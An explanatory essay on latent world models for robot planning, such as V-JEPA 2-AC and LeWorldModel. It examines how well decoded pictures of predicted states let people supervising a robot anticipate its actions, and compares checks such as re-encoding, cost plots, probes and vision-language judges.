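With Dreamer, researchers can turn each imagined step into a picture, but these pictures don't show why the agent acts as it does. As Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) explain in *LeWorldModel*, agents of this type use imagined sequences to train a policy, a network that outputs actions directly, and then run the policy without the world model. The predictions of the last two models in the table determine every action, but training provides no way to view those predictions.

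Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how such a planner works. They froze their video encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's positions and movements. The result is V-JEPA 2-AC, where AC stands for "action-conditioned". The code of one frame has 360,448 numbers, almost twice as many as the frame itself. To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture g of the desired result. The planner scores a movement a by how far the predicted code is from the code of that picture:

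cost(a) = ‖p(z, a) − f(g)‖₁

The planner scores each possible movement by the sum of the absolute differences between the two codes. It starts with 800 random movements, keeps the ten with the lowest scores, and draws 800 new ones that resemble them. After ten rounds, which take 8,000 predictions in total, the arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

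LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million weights and a code of 192 numbers. It trains its encoder and predictor together and prevents collapse with the same second loss term that LeJEPA uses. Maes and colleagues report that it plans up to 48 times faster than a world model built on a large pretrained encoder.

### Why a missing picture matters more here

A researcher who doubts a model's representation of a photograph can look at the photograph. A predicted state has no matching image until the agent has acted, and by then a warning may come too late. Someone supervising a robot that is about to move a cup might want to know beforehand whether its planner predicts that the cup will end up on the shelf or on the floor.

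As planners improve, people also decide less of the plan themselves. When V-JEPA 2-AC picked up an object and put it down elsewhere, a person had supplied three goal pictures, so the intermediate steps were visible from the start: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) kept only the final picture. The ordinary planner then failed in all 50 trials with a cup, because the task requires actions that at first take the arm further from the goal. The paper added a second predictor that looks further ahead and chooses its own intermediate goals, in the form of codes. Success rose from 0 to 70 per cent with the cup and from 0 to 60 per cent with a box.

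The better planner pursues intermediate goals that no person has chosen or seen. The paper decodes some of these goals into pictures for illustration, but the planner doesn't use the pictures. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) turns a written instruction into a series of predicted codes for the agent to reach. The person who wrote the instruction cannot tell from the codes how the model has interpreted it.

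### What a decoder shows for V-JEPA 2-AC

To view the predictions, Assran and colleagues trained a decoder on robot videos to reconstruct frames from the frozen encoder's codes, with squared error as the loss. They then applied it to predicted codes without further training. The decoder draws one picture per code, separately from the other frames, a simple design they chose to make it more useful for interpretation. A decoder that received the whole sequence could keep a cup steady between frames even if the predicted codes did not. Because this decoder draws frames separately, a steady cup is better evidence that the steadiness comes from the predicted codes.

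In one example, Assran and colleagues compared real frames from a recording of the arm moving a cup with two sets of decoded pictures. One set came from the codes of those frames, and the other from predictions that started from the first frame and used the recorded actions. In the predicted sequence, the arm moved, the cup moved with it and the shelf stayed where it was, but the cup was slightly too low in the last frame. They attribute the error in the cup's position to prediction errors that add up over time.

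Decoding the real codes as well helps to locate such faults. The background is also blurred in the pictures from real codes, so the predictor didn't cause the blur. If the cup is at the right height in those pictures but too low in the predicted ones, either the predicted code is wrong or the decoder responds badly to a code unlike those it was trained on.

In another example, the predictor received the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. The decoded cup moved with the arm when the gripper was closed and stayed in place when it was open. The same decoder produced both sequences, so the different outcomes must have come from differences in the predicted codes. This makes the comparison more convincing than a single realistic picture.

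Assran and colleagues conclude that the model has a reasonable understanding of intuitive physics, but a simpler explanation is possible. In robot videos, a closed gripper near a cup is usually holding it, so the predicted code might record only where the closed gripper is, and the decoder might add the cup because it learned that correlation. A closed gripper that passes a cup without touching it would test this. If the decoded cup moved with the gripper, the pictures would reflect the correlation rather than an understanding of grasping.

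### Decoding a code that no image produced

Training a decoder on real codes doesn't determine what it draws for other codes, and a predicted code may be unlike any real one. Suppose an encoder stores the height of a cup twice, each time as a number from 0 at the bottom of the picture to 1 at the top. The two numbers in a real code are then always equal. The table shows three decoders that all draw every real cup correctly.

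| How the decoder computes the height | Real code (0.5, 0.5) | Predicted code (0.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| the first number | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| the average of both numbers | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| three times the first minus twice the second | 0.5 | 1.1 |

No test on real frames can distinguish these decoders. If the goal's code is (0.5, 0.5), the planner's cost for this prediction is 0.3. But the first decoder draws the cup exactly at the goal, which hides the error, while the third puts it above the top of the picture, which makes a moderate error look much worse than it is. The decoded picture therefore can't prove whether the prediction is sound or whether the planner has lost track of the cup.

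De Vries and colleagues reported in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) that the codes MuZero predicts for a series of actions can diverge from those it computes from the actual observations. Assran and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions also become less accurate as the model feeds them back in over more steps.

Uncertainty about the future can also produce unfamiliar codes. LeWorldModel's predictor minimises squared error, so if a cup is equally likely to fall to the left or to the right, the best prediction is the average of the codes for the two outcomes. There may be no image with that code. The decoder could produce two faint cups, or one cup standing upright, although the cup is certain to fall.

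*Flow-JEPA* (Huo, Song and Luo, 2026) replaces this kind of predictor with one that turns random noise into a whole sequence of future codes. Repeated draws can then give different futures instead of their average. This might also make the codes easier to decode, though Huo and colleagues designed it to improve planning.

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) summarizes findings that decoders added to other models also lose content. For LeWorldModel, the loss affects the orientation of the robot's gripper in long predictions, so the predictor or the decoder may be at fault even if the encoder records the orientation well. In other models trained without reconstruction, decoded pictures lacked the texture of the background or, when the background never changed, the arrangement of the objects in front of it. Someone supervising a robot can do without the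 texture of a wall but may need the gripper's angle to tell whether a cup will spill.

An obvious remedy is to train the decoder on predicted codes, each paired with the frame that actually followed. The decoder would then learn to correct typical prediction errors, which would hide them from anyone looking at the pictures. If the predictor always puts the cup slightly too low, for example, the decoder learns to draw it slightly higher. The pictures would forecast the real frames more accurately, but they would be less reliable evidence of the predicted codes that the planner compares with its goal.

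A better check is to encode the decoded picture again and compare the result with the prediction. In the example, the first decoder draws the cup at 0.5, and the encoder turns that picture into (0.5, 0.5). The prediction was (0.5, 0.2), so the mismatch reveals the error before the arm moves. The check still misses details that the encoder doesn't record. These details can't influence the planner, but they may matter to a person, for example if the planner is about to push the cup into a glass that its codes leave out.

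The problem remains even with a built-in decoder. According to Scardecchia and Yang, developers usually build a world model that generates video by training an autoencoder, freezing it, and then training a predictor on its codes. The decoder again learns from real codes but is later used to produce images from predicted ones.

### Does planning improve without reconstruction?

Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video generator that predicts the codes of an autoencoder. They trained Cosmos further on robot videos and planned with both models using the same kind of search. They measured each success rate over ten trials in one laboratory.

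| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Time to plan one action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC is clearly the more practical planner, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reconstruction itself. The Cosmos planner was slow because Cosmos generates each prediction by removing noise in many steps. One prediction took about 0.3 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, so the Cosmos planner tried only 800 movements per action instead of 8,000. It did not lose time drawing pictures, since it also compared codes. The two models also differ in size and training data.

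Developers of decoder-free models argue that the codes these models learn can leave out irrelevant detail. Huo and colleagues tested whether this makes planning robust. In four simulated tasks, they added noise to part of the background, away from the robot and the objects it had to move. LeWorldModel's average success rate fell from 86 to 67 per cent, and on a block-pushing task it fell from 96 to 58. Flow-JEPA's average fell only from 92 to 86 per cent. With 50 trials per task, a success rate near 80 per cent has a standard error of almost 6 points. Small differences between the models could therefore be chance, but LeWorldModel's drop is too large for that.

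A model that is free to ignore the background may still be affected by it, and someone watching decoded predictions might not see this. A decoder trained on clean frames might draw the usual background and not show the noise that is misleading the planner.

Scardecchia and Yang asked whether codes can be both easy to predict and detailed enough to produce pictures. They began with artificial data in which each observation had two numbers that changed with the agent's actions and 100 that were pure noise. Training on reconstruction alone made the codes as hard to predict as the raw data. Contrastive training alone kept the two useful numbers and lost most of the rest. Codes trained with both objectives reconstructed the data nearly as well as those trained on reconstruction alone, and the error in predicting the next code was almost 50 times lower.

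They then continued training an existing image autoencoder on videos of robots, with the extra task of predicting the next frame's code. The autoencoder needed about 35 times as many training steps to reach the same reconstruction quality as one trained without this task. But a world model trained on the resulting codes predicted better, with 14 per cent lower pixel error on unfamiliar robot setups.

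To reduce the training burden, Scardecchia and Yang gave the decoder an earlier frame along with the code, so the code only has to carry what has changed. Compared with ordinary reconstruction training of equal length, this decoder combined with a prediction task lowered errors by 15 to 24 per cent on unfamiliar setups and in long predictions. But the decoder can copy the background from a frame taken before the plan began, which could mislead someone supervising a robot. If the predicted code does not record that the arm will knock over a glass, the picture may still show the glass standing, in perfect detail. The more weight they gave to predictability, the more the decoder depended on the earlier frame.

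### An automatic judge that watches predictions

Scardecchia and Yang measured the quality of predictions and tested how well an outside judge can assess a robot's behaviour from predicted pictures. In the second test, three robot control programs acted inside the world model on 17 tasks, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged whether each attempt had succeeded. They then correlated these success rates with those of real robots. They did not test whether a planner succeeds more often with the predictions.

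| Training of the autoencoder | Ten generation steps | Two generation steps |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond the original | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| reconstruction alone | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| reconstruction and code prediction, with an earlier frame | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The standard errors are between 0.07 and 0.10, so the differences with ten steps could be due to chance. The gain from the new training is clear when predictions use two steps and need much less computation. Even the highest correlation, 0.67, accounts for less than half of the variation in real success rates. A supervisor who relied on such a judge would still approve some plans that fail and reject some that work.

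### Checks that need no pictures

Researchers can learn a lot about a planner from its costs and predictions alone. Assran and colleagues plotted V-JEPA 2-AC's cost for many possible movements towards a goal 10 centimetres away. The cost was lowest for a movement of about 5 centimetres in the right direction. Such a plot shows which action the planner would choose, without a decoder that could add information of its own.

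They also moved the robot at random, used the planner to infer the movement between each pair of successive frames, and compared its estimates with the true movements. The estimates were off by about 1.6 centimetres on movements of roughly 5 centimetres. Most of the error was a rotation that depended on the camera's position, which suggests that the planner got the direction of the robot's axes wrong. An error this small would be hard to notice in a blurred picture, but it can be measured this way, and a simple correction could remove most of it.

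Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel reliably detects physically implausible events by measuring surprise. A researcher can do this without a decoder by comparing the predicted code with the code of the next frame, but only after the robot has acted. Maes and colleagues also used probes to read physical quantities from the codes. Applied to a predicted code, a probe could estimate where the cup will be before the arm moves, but it has the same weakness as a decoder if it was trained only on real codes.

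### The arguments about oversight

Developers defend leaving out the decoder mainly on practical grounds. Barbeau and colleagues argue that rendering imagined futures takes a lot of computation and moves the planner away from the codes in which the model makes its predictions. Assran and colleagues add that research on video generation often emphasises visual quality over planning.

These are good reasons not to use pictures in the search, but they don't rule out showing the result to a person. The planner has to score 8,000 movements, but a supervisor only needs to see the predicted outcome of the one the planner selects, and decoding that single code takes little compute. V-JEPA 2 and the work on hierarchical planning already use decoders this way, for illustration.

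However, decoded predictions are open to Liu's attribution problem. Scardecchia and Yang raise a different objection, that codes which discard fine detail give a vision-language judge less information. A better decoder cannot restore that detail. They make this point about training and evaluating robots, but it applies equally to safety. A hairline crack in a cup hardly helps to predict the next frame, so a predictive code may omit it, yet a person who saw the crack might stop the robot from pouring in hot water.

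Supporters can reply that the supervisor also has the current camera picture, which shows the crack whether or not the code does. But the camera can't show the outcome the planner expects. A fair test of decoded predictions would therefore give one group of people the current picture and the planned movement, give another group the decoded outcome as well, and count how many times each group stops a plan that is about to fail.
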